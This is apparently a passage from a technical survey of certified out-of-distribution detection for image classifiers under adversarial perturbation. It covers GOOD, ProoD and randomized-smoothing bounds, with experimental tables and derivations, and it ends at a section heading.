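M is the number of outliers in the batch. The subscript in a model's name gives q in percent. GOOD₈₀ applies the worst-case loss to 102 of the 128 outliers in each batch and the clean loss to the other 26. GOOD₁₀₀ uses the worst-case loss for every outlier, while GOOD₀ never uses it and amounts to a variant of Outlier Exposure.

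This sorting needs no labels because it is based on the network's bounds for each outlier. In example batches from late in CIFAR-10 training, the exempt group contains the pictures with objects from CIFAR-10 classes. For MNIST it contains the darker pictures, and for SVHN those with few objects. The exemption applies only during training. At test time, Bitterwolf and colleagues compute a bound for every outlier, easy or hard, and include all of these bounds in the GAUC.

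### Results on digits and house numbers

MNIST and SVHN images look very different from most photographs, so the training outliers rarely conflict with them. GOOD₁₀₀ gives the best overall results on both datasets. The table shows Bitterwolf and colleagues' results for these two models, in percent, with each certified bound averaged over the outlier test set.

| Classifier | Outliers | Mean certified bound | Clean AUC | GAUC |
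|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, radius 0.3 | FashionMNIST (clothing) | 40.8 | 100.0 | 78.0 |
| | Greyscale CIFAR-10 | 11.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| | EMNIST (handwritten letters) | 99.2 | 99.0 | 3.3 |
| SVHN house numbers, radius 0.03 | CIFAR-100 | 16.7 | 99.6 | 97.3 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 14.5 | 99.7 | 98.1 |
| | Classrooms (LSUN) | 12.1 | 99.9 | 98.9 |

The paper's strongest result is on SVHN, where an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.03 provably cannot lower the AUC for detecting CIFAR-100 outliers below 97.3%. The classifier labels 96.3% of house numbers correctly, compared with 95.5% for the same network with either plain training or Outlier Exposure. On MNIST, accuracy falls from 99.4% to 98.7%.

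GOOD₁₀₀ clearly fails to be robust on letters. It does very well on clean letters, although its training outliers were photographs. Its average confidence on them is 27.1%, compared with 87.9% for Outlier Exposure and 98.4% for GOOD₁₀₀ on real digits. Some confusion is unavoidable, since a handwritten "l" can look exactly like a "1". But almost none of this low confidence is provable, as the average confidence bound of 99.2% is close to vacuous and the GAUC is 3.3%. The classifier also does badly when attacked, so the looseness of IBP is only part of the explanation.

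Other datasets suggest that the trouble comes more from handwriting than from letters. GOOD₁₀₀ has a GAUC of 99.3% on notMNIST, which contains the letters A to J in computer fonts, but 1.8% on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Its clean AUC on Omniglot is still 98.6%. The network must respond to thin pen strokes to read digits, and a collection of photographs contains few examples that would teach it to ignore strokes that form something else.

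### The price on CIFAR-10

When GOOD is trained on CIFAR-10, each increase in the share of outliers trained with the worst-case loss improves the guarantee on CIFAR-100 but worsens detection of clean CIFAR-100 images.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, clean AUC | CIFAR-100, GAUC | SVHN, clean AUC | SVHN, GAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD₀ | 89.8 | 81.0 | 92.9 | 0.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
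| GOOD₄₀ | 89.5 | 77.1 | 89.6 | 24.8 | 95.4 | 24.9 |
| GOOD₈₀ | 90.1 | 64.1 | 85.6 | 42.3 | 94.0 | 38.0 |
| GOOD₉₀ | 90.2 | 55.6 | 81.7 | 49.6 | 91.4 | 46.9 |
| GOOD₁₀₀ | 90.1 | 49.6 | 70.0 | 54.2 | 75.5 | 56.9 |

On CIFAR-100, going from GOOD₀ to GOOD₈₀ lowers the clean AUC by 7.3 points and raises the guaranteed AUC by 42.3 points. Going from GOOD₈₀ to GOOD₁₀₀ lowers the clean AUC by another 15.6 points and raises the guaranteed AUC by only 11.9, which leaves GOOD₁₀₀ worse than a plain classifier at detecting clean CIFAR-100 images. Bitterwolf and colleagues consider GOOD₈₀ arguably the best compromise. Its clean AUC is slightly higher than the plain classifier's 84.3% and clearly lower than Outlier Exposure's 92.4%.

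The confidence column shows that the loss comes from heavy overlap between the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 distributions. GOOD₁₀₀ has an average confidence of only 49.6% on real CIFAR-10 images, and its certified bound on CIFAR-100 images averages 46.0%. On SVHN, by contrast, the corresponding averages are 91.5% and 16.7%. For GOOD₈₀, the average bound on CIFAR-100 images is 64.4%, about the same as its average confidence on CIFAR-10. The chimpanzee, with its bound of 22.7%, was therefore a much easier case than most.

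A GAUC of 42.3% is too low to rely on, but it is enough to prove that GOOD₈₀ is more robust on this task than Outlier Exposure, whose AUC fell to 11.0% under attack.

### What "worst case" covers

The NeurIPS reviewer who wrote the most detailed review of Bitterwolf and colleagues' paper considered its main weakness to be the phrase "worst case OOD detection". The reviewer found the phrase misleading because it suggested a guarantee for any outlier, not only within the balls around given ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues agreed that the phrase was ambiguous and proposed "adversarially robust OOD detection" instead. The reviewer raised the score from 5 to 8 but remained concerned that training outliers may not be representative of the outliers a system meets in use.

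The objection is logically correct, but how much it matters in practice has to be measured. One way is to compare the GAUC on held-out pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of the training outliers, with the GAUC on other datasets. For the SVHN classifier, GOOD₁₀₀, it is 96.8% on the held-out pictures and 98.9% on classrooms. Only smooth noise, which resembles the blurry backgrounds of house numbers, is much harder, at 73.5%. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, GOOD₈₀, the GAUC is 55.9% on the held-out pictures, 55.2% on classrooms and 38.0% on SVHN. The guarantee is weaker for some new datasets, but the GAUC stays above zero.

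CIFAR-100 is weaker evidence than these datasets because it comes from the same collection as the training outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed CIFAR-100 images from the outliers, but other pictures of the same objects probably remained.

The MNIST classifier is an example of the problem the reviewer feared. Its GAUC is 97.7% on held-out images of the kind used as training outliers, but 3.3% on handwritten letters. Someone who saw only the first figure would have no reason to expect the second. The reviewer's reservation therefore holds for outliers that share basic features with the in-distribution data and are missing from the training outliers.

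A later experiment by Meinke and colleagues shows that the carry-over doesn't depend on one particular collection of images. They retrained GOOD with OpenImages, another large set of photographs, instead of 80 Million Tiny Images because of concerns about offensive labels in the latter. The retrained GOOD₈₀ had a GAUC of 47.1% on CIFAR-100, 43.4% on SVHN and 70.6% on classrooms.

The bounds also extend to some perturbations larger than those used in training. At a radius of 0.03, three times the training radius, the original GOOD₈₀ still has a GAUC of 32.6% on CIFAR-100, down from 42.3%. For the SVHN classifier, doubling the radius to 0.06 lowers the GAUC on CIFAR-100 from 97.3% to 80.6%.

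### Why accuracy survives

Certified classifiers usually make many more mistakes than ordinary ones. When Gowal and colleagues used IBP to certify class labels on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 (about 0.008), the classifier's accuracy on clean images was 71.2%. GOOD₈₀ reaches 90.1% with a slightly larger radius. On SVHN, the IBP classifier reached 85.2% at radius 0.01, while GOOD₁₀₀ reaches 96.3% at radius 0.03. The loss of accuracy can be much larger on a harder task. On ImageNet with 1,000 classes and images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, IBP training raised the clean error rate from 48.8% to 84.0% at a radius of only 1/255.

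Certifying labels and certifying low confidence on outliers constrain the network on different inputs. To certify labels, Gowal and colleagues apply the worst-case loss to in-distribution images. The network must keep the cat logit above the other nine throughout the ball around every training photograph of a cat, and must do the same for the dog logit around a similar-looking dog. This makes it hard to use the fine details that distinguish the two, because IBP adds up every way in which a small change could disturb them. GOOD trains on clean in-distribution images with the ordinary loss, so the network can remain sensitive to those details. But this training gives no robustness on in-distribution images, where IBP can certify GOOD's confidence only at very small radii.

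Outliers are also easier to certify because they all have the same target, equal logits. A ReLU network can reach this target by switching neurons off. If every neuron in some layer receives a negative input throughout the ball, the layer outputs exactly zero, so its intervals have zero width, all later layers are constant, and IBP is exact. Bitterwolf and colleagues observed that most outliers for their MNIST models lie in regions where the output is constant. Class labels can't be certified this way because predicting them depends on some neurons being active.

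Accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, so a classifier can become much less confident without making more mistakes. On CIFAR-10, GOOD₁₀₀ has the same accuracy as the plain network, 90.1%, but its average confidence is about half as high, and its clean AUC drops accordingly. Training for certified labels increases the error rate, while training for certified outliers on CIFAR-10 mainly worsens clean detection.

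Recent work on certifying labels has reduced the accuracy lost to certified training but not eliminated the loss. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, training on the IBP loss alone constrains the network too strongly, and current methods mix that loss with one computed on attacked images. The mixture is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a separate verifier has to prove robustness after training. GOOD's quantile loss also relaxes the worst-case objective, but by exempting some outliers entirely.

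The claim that GOOD loses almost no accuracy also depends on the baseline. The plain classifier with 90.1% accuracy uses the same shallow network as GOOD, which Bitterwolf and colleagues chose because it works with IBP. In experiments by Meinke and colleagues, a ResNet-18, a standard deeper network, reaches 95.0%, while their retrained versions of GOOD₈₀ and GOOD₁₀₀ reach 87.4% and 87.0%. The change of training outliers may explain some of that gap, but even the original GOOD models are about five points behind the ResNet. The NeurIPS meta-review had asked Bitterwolf and colleagues to state such limits clearly, including their inability to train deeper models.

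The reviewer who objected to "worst case" also pointed out that a classifier's confidence isn't the only possible detection score. One could instead train a separate two-class model to detect outliers. That model could be small enough to certify, so the classifier could be larger.

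## Can a small certified network protect a large uncertified classifier?

ProoD (Provable out-of-Distribution detector), which Meinke and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2022, combines a large uncertified classifier with a much smaller discriminator. The classifier labels the images, and the discriminator outputs the probability that an input is in-distribution. Only the discriminator needs IBP bounds.

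ProoD merges the outputs of the discriminator and the classifier into a single confidence, because a network that IBP can certify is too weak a detector to decide alone what to accept. For CIFAR-10, the discriminator's clean AUC against CIFAR-100 outliers is 62.9%, compared with 90.0% for the confidence of a plain ResNet-18.

### Mixing the classifier with a uniform guess

Let d(x) be the discriminator's output and p(y | x, in) the classifier's probability for class y. The law of total probability gives

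p(y | x) = p(y | x, in) · d(x) + p(y | x, out) · (1 − d(x)).

An outlier belongs to none of the classes, so it gives no reason to prefer one label over another. Meinke and colleagues therefore set p(y | x, out) to 1/K, and the joint model becomes

p(y | x) = p(y | x, in) · d(x) + (1 − d(x))/K.

This formula multiplies every class probability by the same positive number and then adds the same constant. The most likely class stays the same, so the joint model is exactly as accurate as the classifier inside it. If c(x) is the classifier's own largest probability, the confidence of the joint model is

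Conf(x) = 1/K + d(x) · (c(x) − 1/K).

The second term is a product, so the joint confidence is low if either factor is small. On an unaltered outlier, a classifier trained with Outlier Exposure usually has c(x) close to 1/K, so the joint confidence is low even if the discriminator is wrong. An attacker may push c close to 1, but a low d still keeps the joint confidence low. Meinke and colleagues call this redundancy the key idea of ProoD.

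The certificate follows from the fact that no probability exceeds 1. Putting c(z′) ≤ 1 into the formula gives, for every z′ in the ball around an outlier z,

Conf(z′) ≤ (K−1)/K · max d + 1/K,

where max d is the largest discriminator output in the ball. The classifier no longer appears on the right-hand side. The proof already concedes that the attacker can drive it to full certainty in a wrong class, so its depth, size and architecture make no difference to the bound. With ten classes and a discriminator output of at most 0.2 in the ball, the confidence is at most 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28.

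GOOD certifies the classifier itself and needs it to be shallow, whereas ProoD uses a ResNet-18 for CIFAR and a ResNet-50 for Restricted ImageNet, a dataset of nine animal groups.

### One bound instead of K²

The discriminator is a five-layer network with a single output g(x), which the logistic function turns into a probability:

d(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g(x))).

Its training loss treats the two kinds of input differently:

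loss = E[ log(1 + exp(−g(x))) ] + E[ log(1 + exp(ḡ(z))) ].

The first average is the ordinary binary classification loss over in-distribution images x. The second is over training outliers z and uses ḡ(z), the upper bound that IBP gives for g over the whole ball of radius 0.01 around z. Minimising it pushes the discriminator's score down everywhere in that ball. The first average uses no such bound because ProoD, like GOOD, gives no guarantee against attacks on in-distribution images.

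GOOD needs an upper bound on the difference between every pair of logits, which means 90 bounds per outlier for ten classes and 999,000 for a thousand. ProoD needs one bound per outlier, whatever the number of classes. ProoD's loss is also easier to minimise. Its slope with respect to the bound ḡ is 1/(1 + exp(−ḡ)), which is close to 1 when the bound is very loose, so outliers with bad bounds still produce a useful gradient. GOOD's confidence bound has a slope of practically zero in the same situation.

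Training still has to start gradually, so Meinke and colleagues raise both the radius and the weight of the outlier term from zero to their final values over the first 300 of 1,000 epochs. They report that 100 epochs would have been enough for CIFAR. They found the process very stable, whereas GOOD's training sometimes fails.

One unusual constraint is that all the weights of the discriminator's last layer must be negative. The last hidden layer consists of ReLU outputs, which are never negative, so each active neuron can only lower the score. IBP's upper limit then depends only on the lower limits of these neurons:

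ḡ(z) = Σⱼ wⱼ · loⱼ + b,  with every wⱼ < 0.

To certify an outlier, the discriminator needs neurons that provably stay active throughout the ball. The constraint also makes the joint confidence provably fall to 1/K along almost any straight line away from the data, because the active neurons' outputs keep growing and drive g towards minus infinity. Meinke and colleagues observed no loss of accuracy or detection performance from the constraint.

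The discriminator takes up 11 MB, compared with 135 MB for GOOD's network, and increases the classifier's memory use by less than a third. A larger discriminator may not help. When Meinke and colleagues trained ten discriminators for CIFAR-10 with five to eight layers and very different widths, the GAUC on CIFAR-100 stayed between about 58% and 63% and showed no relation to size.

### Training the classifier around the discriminator

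Once the discriminator is trained, its weights stay fixed, because changing the weights would mean its certified bounds were no longer controlled. Meinke and colleagues then train the classifier with the Outlier Exposure loss, applied to the joint probabilities p(y | x) rather than the classifier's own. They call this semi-joint training.

The alternative is to train a classifier with Outlier Exposure alone and combine it with the discriminator afterwards. Meinke and colleagues found that semi-joint training gave better guarantees than this at about the same clean AUC, but the gain varied a lot. The GAUC on SVHN rose from 51.8% to 53.3% for the CIFAR-10 classifier and from 19.5% to 19.7% for the CIFAR-100 classifier. For Restricted ImageNet, it rose from 50.1% to 57.5% on flower photographs and from 59.7% to 67.4% on aircraft.

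Separate training adds a guarantee to a classifier already in use without changing its weights or predictions. Stoica and colleagues criticise adversarially trained detectors for changing the classifier. Their smoothing defence leaves it unchanged and needs no second network, but it has no certificate. ProoD requires the classifier's owner to train a discriminator and find suitable outliers to train it on.

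### The bias shift

The discriminator's loss gives equal weight to in-distribution images and to outliers under worst-case perturbation. This amounts to assuming that half of all inputs are outliers, which lowers the discriminator's output for all inputs, including real photographs. Suppose, again with ten classes, that the discriminator gives a real photograph an output of 0.05. Even if the classifier assigns probability 1 to one class, the joint confidence is only 0.145. A clean outlier with a discriminator output of 0.3 and a classifier probability of 0.3 gets 0.16 and ranks above the photograph.

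Meinke and colleagues correct this by adding a constant Δ, the bias shift, to the discriminator's output g before they train the classifier. The odds d/(1 − d) equal exp(g), so the shift multiplies them by exp(Δ), which is about 20 for Δ = 3. The photograph's confidence then rises to 0.56 and the outlier's to only 0.28, which puts them in the right order.

If the discriminator were perfect, a shift of Δ would exactly correct for in-distribution inputs being exp(Δ) times as common as outliers. A shift of 3 corresponds to about 5% outliers, and a shift of 5 to less than 1%. An operator who knows the true share of outliers could set Δ to match.

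The shift also raises the certified bound. The outlier with a discriminator bound of 0.2 has odds of 0.25, which become about 5.0 after a shift of 3. Its discriminator bound is then 0.83, and its certified confidence rises from 0.28 to 0.9 × 0.83 + 0.1 = 0.85.

The shift raises the scores of real photographs as well as the certified bounds of outliers, so the higher bounds do not by themselves lower the GAUC. Suppose a real photograph x scores higher than the certified bound of an outlier z. The joint confidence of x is at most (K−1)/K · d(x) + 1/K, so d(x) must exceed the discriminator's bound for z. The discriminator alone therefore provably ranks every pair correctly that ProoD does, which makes its GAUC a ceiling for ProoD's. The shift does not change this ceiling, because it preserves the order of the discriminator's outputs. ProoD would reach the ceiling if the classifier were completely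 certain about every real photograph. Any shortfall comes from the classifier's uncertainty, and after the shift, less uncertainty is enough to put a photograph's score below an outlier's bound.

The table shows this for the outlier with an original discriminator bound of 0.2 and a photograph with an original discriminator output of 0.5. The last column is the probability that the classifier must give its chosen label so that the photograph ranks above the outlier's certified bound.

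| Δ | Discriminator bound, outlier | Certified confidence, outlier | Discriminator output, photograph | Classifier probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 46% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 89% |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 98% |

The classifier can be unsure when there is no shift, but it has to be almost certain when the shift is 5. As Δ grows further, d approaches 1 for every input, so the joint model approaches the plain classifier and the certified bound becomes vacuous.

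For this reason Meinke and colleagues do not let training choose Δ. The classification loss rewards high confidence on real photographs, so training would raise Δ until the guarantee disappeared. Instead, they train a classifier for each whole-number Δ from 0 to 6 and test them on images from the same source as the training outliers. Among the classifiers with a better clean AUC than Outlier Exposure, they keep the one with the highest GAUC. If there are none, they keep the one with the highest clean AUC. This rule selected a Δ of 3 for CIFAR-10, 5 for CIFAR-100 and 4 for Restricted ImageNet.

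### What ProoD achieves

ProoD correctly classifies 94.99% of CIFAR-10 images, 77.16% of CIFAR-100 images and 97.25% of Restricted ImageNet images, compared with 94.91%, 77.25% and 97.10% for Outlier Exposure with the same classifier architectures. The table gives Meinke and colleagues' detection results, in percent, at radius 0.01. Outlier Exposure has a GAUC of 0.0 everywhere.

| Classifier | Outliers | Outlier Exposure, clean AUC | ProoD, clean AUC | ProoD, GAUC | Discriminator alone, clean AUC | Discriminator alone, GAUC |
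|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 91.1 | 89.8 | 46.1 | 62.9 | 57.1 |
| | SVHN | 97.3 | 98.3 | 53.3 | 72.6 | 65.6 |
| | Classrooms (LSUN) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 58.3 | 78.1 | 71.5 |
| | Smooth noise | 99.9 | 99.9 | 38.2 | 59.2 | 49.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 77.4 | 76.6 | 17.3 | 56.1 | 52.1 |
| | SVHN | 92.3 | 91.5 | 19.7 | 61.0 | 58.2 |
| | Classrooms (LSUN) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 22.5 | 70.4 | 66.9 |
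| | Smooth noise | 99.5 | 98.9 | 9.0 | 29.6 | 26.4 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 96.9 | 96.9 | 57.5 | 81.5 | 76.8 |
| | Aircraft | 99.7 | 99.8 | 67.4 | 92.8 | 89.3 |
| | Cars | 99.9 | 99.9 | 65.7 | 90.7 | 86.9 |
| | Smooth noise | 98.0 | 98.6 | 52.7 | 81.0 | 74.0 |

On CIFAR-10, ProoD's guarantees are in the same range as those of the retrained GOOD₈₀, better on SVHN and worse on classrooms, but ProoD's accuracy is 7.6 points higher. The guarantees also extend to other kinds of outliers. Across the twelve outlier sets that Meinke and colleagues tested with this classifier, the GAUC ranges from 35.0% on uniform noise to 82.2% on crops from LSUN photographs. On held-out images from OpenImages, the source of the training outliers, it is 47.7%, lower than on several sets not used in training.

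The discriminator alone has a better GAUC in every row, as the ceiling requires, but a much worse clean AUC. The gap in GAUC is widest for CIFAR-100, where GAUC on SVHN falls from 58.2% for the discriminator to 19.7% for ProoD. The CIFAR-100 classifier has the largest shift and is the least accurate of the three. At a shift of 5, almost the only photographs that count toward the guarantee are those the classifier labels with near certainty.

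Smooth noise on CIFAR-100 is an extreme case of the division of labour between the two networks. The discriminator's clean AUC is 29.6%, worse than guessing, because it scores the noise as more in-distribution than most real photographs. The classifier compensates for this on unperturbed noise, and the joint model reaches an AUC of 98.9%. But the certificate relies on the discriminator alone, so the GAUC is 9.0%.

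The guarantees are best on Restricted ImageNet, higher than on the much smaller CIFAR images. Meinke and colleagues believe the ImageNet guarantees are the first worst-case guarantees for outlier detection on high-resolution images. The task is easier in one respect, because the dataset's nine groups of animals are easy to tell from aircraft and cars. Flowers are harder because some of the animals are insects photographed on flowers, and flowers have the lowest GAUC of the three natural-image sets.

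### How free is "almost for free"?

The paper's title describes provable detection as "(Almost) for Free", which mostly holds for clean performance. ProoD's accuracy is within 0.15 points of Outlier Exposure's on all three tasks. Its clean AUC is at most 1.3 points lower in the twelve detection comparisons, and higher in three of them. When Meinke and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment five times with 80 Million Tiny Images as the training outliers, average accuracy was 95.60% for ProoD and 95.56% for Outlier Exposure, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

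The same training outliers gave a less favourable result for CIFAR-100. The selection rule chose a shift of only 1, and the clean AUC against CIFAR-10 was 80.5%, compared with 83.9% for Outlier Exposure. Accuracy was also half a point lower. But the GAUC on SVHN was 33.9%, compared with 19.7% for the version trained with OpenImages. A better discriminator and the smaller shift both contributed to that gain.

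The main drawback is therefore a weaker guarantee. Keeping clean detection at the level of Outlier Exposure lowers the GAUC by 11 to 44 points from what the discriminator could certify by itself on the same natural-image outliers. An operator who fears attacks more than ordinary mistakes could pick a smaller Δ, but would get more errors on clean outliers.

Training takes longer too. On one graphics card, the CIFAR discriminator needs about 16 hours and the classifier a little over four. Trying all seven shifts means training seven classifiers, which takes about 30 hours, while Outlier Exposure needs one run. This is still much less computation than adversarial training at ImageNet resolution, which Meinke and colleagues found infeasible. At test time, the method adds one pass through a small network.

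ProoD also depends on having suitable training outliers, as its developers acknowledge. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) lists this reliance among ProoD's practical limitations, along with the poor scaling of IBP to larger models. The scaling objection applies only to the discriminator, since IBP is not applied to the classifier. It still matters because the discriminator limits the guarantee, and making it bigger did not raise that limit.

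### Larger radii and robust classifiers

A radius of 0.01 is small by the standards of research on adversarial attacks, which often uses 8/255, or about 0.031. Meinke and colleagues also certified the same models at 8/255, roughly triple the radius, without retraining. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the GAUC fell from 46.1% to 39.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 53.3% to 46.9% on SVHN. The losses were larger for Restricted ImageNet, where the GAUC fell from 57.5% to 42.8% on flowers and from 67.4% to 57.0% on aircraft. The guarantees for the CIFAR-100 classifier were already weak and lost only a few points. The CIFAR-10 results show that the discriminator's bounds do not collapse just outside the ball it was trained on.

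ProoD does not address attacks on in-distribution images, but it can be combined with any classifier, including one that resists them. Without retraining, Meinke and colleagues combined their discriminator, using a shift of 3, with a published ResNet-18 that correctly labels 87.35% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 58.5% of images under attack at radius 8/255. The joint model always predicts the same class as the classifier, so both accuracies stay the same. The clean AUC changed by −0.1 to +0.4 points on the four outlier sets.

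The guarantee was much weaker with the robust classifier than with the ordinary one. GAUC was 14.3% rather than 46.1% on CIFAR-100, and 17.9% rather than 53.3% on SVHN. Both models use the same discriminator and shift, so the difference must come from the robust classifier's lower confidence on real photographs. Attacks at radius 0.01 only reduced the robust model's AUC on CIFAR-100 to 75.6%, and most of that resistance comes from the classifier. ProoD's guarantee doesn't reflect this resistance, because the bound assumes that an attacker can make the classifier completely certain.

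## What can randomized smoothing guarantee about an outlier's score?

Unlike ProoD, randomized smoothing can certify a large network itself. It needs only the network's outputs on noisy copies of an input, so the network can have any size and architecture. But the guarantee applies to a modified version of the score, holds in an l2 ball and has a small probability of being wrong.

### Averaging over noisy copies

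Let h be a detection score between 0 and 1, such as confidence. Its smoothed version H is the average score over copies of the input with random noise added:

H(z) = E[ h(z + δ) ],  δ ~ N(0, σ²I).

Randomized smoothing adds independent normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to each pixel value. The noisy copies of z form a cloud around it. An attacker who changes z to z′ moves the centre of the cloud by r, the Euclidean distance between them. If r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the average scores over the two clouds can't be very different.

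Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the best possible guarantee for classifiers, where every noisy copy votes for a class and the most popular class wins. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, proved a version for any score between 0 and 1, which is the one an outlier detector needs. If H(z) = p, then for every z′ within Euclidean distance r of z,

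H(z′) ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ ).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.84) ≈ 1.

### Why the bound holds

The proof uses only the facts that h lies between 0 and 1 and that its average around z is p. It finds the function with these properties that has the highest average around z′.

Let μ and μ′ be the probability densities of the noisy copies of z and z′. At a point t, their ratio is

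μ′(t)/μ(t) = exp( (z′ − z)·(t − z)/σ² − r²/(2σ²) ).

The ratio depends only on how far t lies from z in the direction of the attack, and it grows in that direction. The worst function h\* is therefore 1 at every point beyond some plane perpendicular to the attack and 0 everywhere else. The plane is placed so that the average of h\* around z equals p.

No other function h with the same average around z has a higher average around z′ than h\*. Let k be the value of μ′/μ on the plane. Beyond the plane, μ′ ≥ kμ and h\* = 1 ≥ h. On the near side, μ′ ≤ kμ and h\* = 0 ≤ h. The product (h\* − h)(μ′ − kμ) is therefore never negative, and neither is its integral over all points. The kμ term integrates to zero because both functions average p around z, so the average of h\* around z′ is at least as high as that of h.

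The noise along the attack direction is normal with standard deviation σ. A share p of the noisy copies of z lies beyond the plane, so the plane is at distance −σΦ⁻¹(p) from z. The plane is closer to z′ by r, so the share of the copies of z′ beyond it, which is the average of h\* around z′, is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ). A smaller r gives a smaller value, so the bound holds for the whole ball.

Nobody can improve this bound without knowing more about h, because h\* reaches it. Cohen and colleagues use the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics in their version of the argument. Salman and colleagues instead show, for σ = 1, that the slope of Φ⁻¹(H) never exceeds 1. *MACER* (2020), a paper on training networks for smoothing, gives the same result for any σ, with a maximum slope of 1/σ.

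### A simpler bound and low scores

Salman and colleagues also prove that H itself has a slope of at most √(2/π)/σ, which gives

H(z′) ≤ p + √(2/π) · r/σ ≈ p + 0.8 · r/σ.

The table compares the two bounds. Values above 1 are vacuous.

| Smoothed score p | Tight bound, r = σ/2 | Simple bound, r = σ/2 | Tight bound, r = σ | Simple bound, r = σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
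| 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 1.30 |

The simple bound is looser than necessary because its proof uses only the fact that |h| ≤ 1. Subtracting 1/2 from h leaves its slopes unchanged and puts all its values between −1/2 and 1/2, which halves the constant. For p = 0.2, the straight line then gives 0.40 and 0.60, much closer to the tight bound's 0.37 and 0.56.

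Both bounds hold for every p, however low. The best-known formula in this field, σΦ⁻¹(p), gives the radius within which a smoothed classifier provably keeps its label, where p is here the winning class's share of the votes. This radius is positive only if p is above one half, because the formula certifies a majority vote. A bound on a score doesn't need that condition. The tight bound helps most for outliers with low scores. For example, if an outlier's smoothed score is 0.01, it stays below about 0.093 for r = σ.

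### Getting more out of the same noisy copies

The tight bound is the best possible if only p is known about h, but a detector's operator usually knows more, for example that confidence can't fall below 1/K. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, state the bound for scores between any two limits a and b by rescaling the score to run from 0 to 1. With ten classes, an average confidence of 0.2 is one ninth of the way from 0.1 to 1. At r = σ, rescaling lowers the bound from 0.56 to 0.47.

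The spread of the scores over the noisy copies is more valuable still. The worst case h\* gives some copies a score of 1 and the rest 0, which looks nothing like a detector that gives every noisy copy about 0.2. Kumar and colleagues use the whole distribution of scores. With a single cut-off s, their upper bound reduces to

H(z′) ≤ s + (1 − s) · Φ( Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ ),

where q is the share of z's noisy copies that score s or more. The reasoning is short: count every score below s as s and every other score as 1, then apply the tight bound to the share q.

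Suppose all of 100,000 noisy copies score just under 0.2. Kumar and colleagues allow for sampling error with an inequality that, at a failure probability of 0.001, limits q to 0.0062 for s = 0.2. At r = σ the bound is then 0.25, compared with 0.56 from the average alone. Their experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet use only the corresponding lower bound, because they wanted to guarantee high confidence in a predicted class. They prove the upper bound, which matters for outliers, but report no measurements of it.

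The score also depends on the order of averaging. A detector can average each class's probability over the noisy copies and then take the largest average, instead of averaging the confidence. The tight bound applies to each class's average and hence to the largest. If the classifier assigns probability 1 to cat on half of an outlier's noisy copies and probability 1 to dog on the other half, the average confidence is 1, but the largest average probability is 0.5.

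### Estimating the average

No one can compute H(z) exactly for a neural network, so a program draws n noisy copies, averages their scores and adds a margin for sampling error. *Robust and Accurate* (2022) describes the standard procedure for classifiers. A small batch of copies picks the likely winning class. A second, larger batch gives a lower limit on that class's share of the votes, using the Clopper–Pearson method for yes-or-no outcomes. Scores between 0 and 1 aren't yes-or-no outcomes, but Hoeffding's inequality covers them. With probability at least 1 − α, the true average is at most

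p̄ = sample average + √( ln(1/α) / (2n) ).

The tight bound rises with p, so it remains valid when p̄ replaces p. The usual settings, which Salman and colleagues also use, are n = 100,000 and α = 0.001. The table shows the results for a sample average of 0.2.

| Noisy copies | Upper limit p̄ | Certified bound at r = σ |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| 100,000 | 0.206 | 0.57 |

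The failure probability α limits the chance that an unusually low sample average makes the bound too low, and it doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. Across 10,000 test outliers with α = 0.001, the expected number of wrong bounds is at most ten, which could raise a guaranteed AUC by about 0.1 points. Setting α = 10⁻⁷ for each outlier makes all 10,000 bounds hold together with probability at least 99.9%, and it increases the margin at 100,000 noisy copies only from 0.006 to 0.009. Halving the margin at a fixed α takes four times as many copies.

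### The guarantee belongs to the smoothed model

The bound limits only the smoothed score H(z′), so an attacker may still find a point where the original detector's score h(z′) is 1. To get the guarantee, the operator must use the smoothed score, which means running the network on many noisy copies of every input. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the time needed for prediction and certification as the method's main weakness.

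The score in use is also an estimate of H(z′). With 100 noisy copies per input, the chance that it exceeds the true value by more than 0.19 is at most 0.001. An operator who accepts inputs above a threshold τ must add this margin to the certified bound. The system must also draw fresh noise for each input, because an attacker who knew the noise in advance could choose z′ to exploit it.

Smoothing also changes the scores of in-distribution inputs. More noise gives a larger radius for the same bound but obscures more of the image. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers, trained on noisy images, labelled 67% of clean photographs correctly at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0. A network trained without noise usually does worse, so the operator has to retrain it or remove the noise first, for example with a diffusion model, as Franco and colleagues do in their detector DISTRO.

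### Medians for scores without a limit

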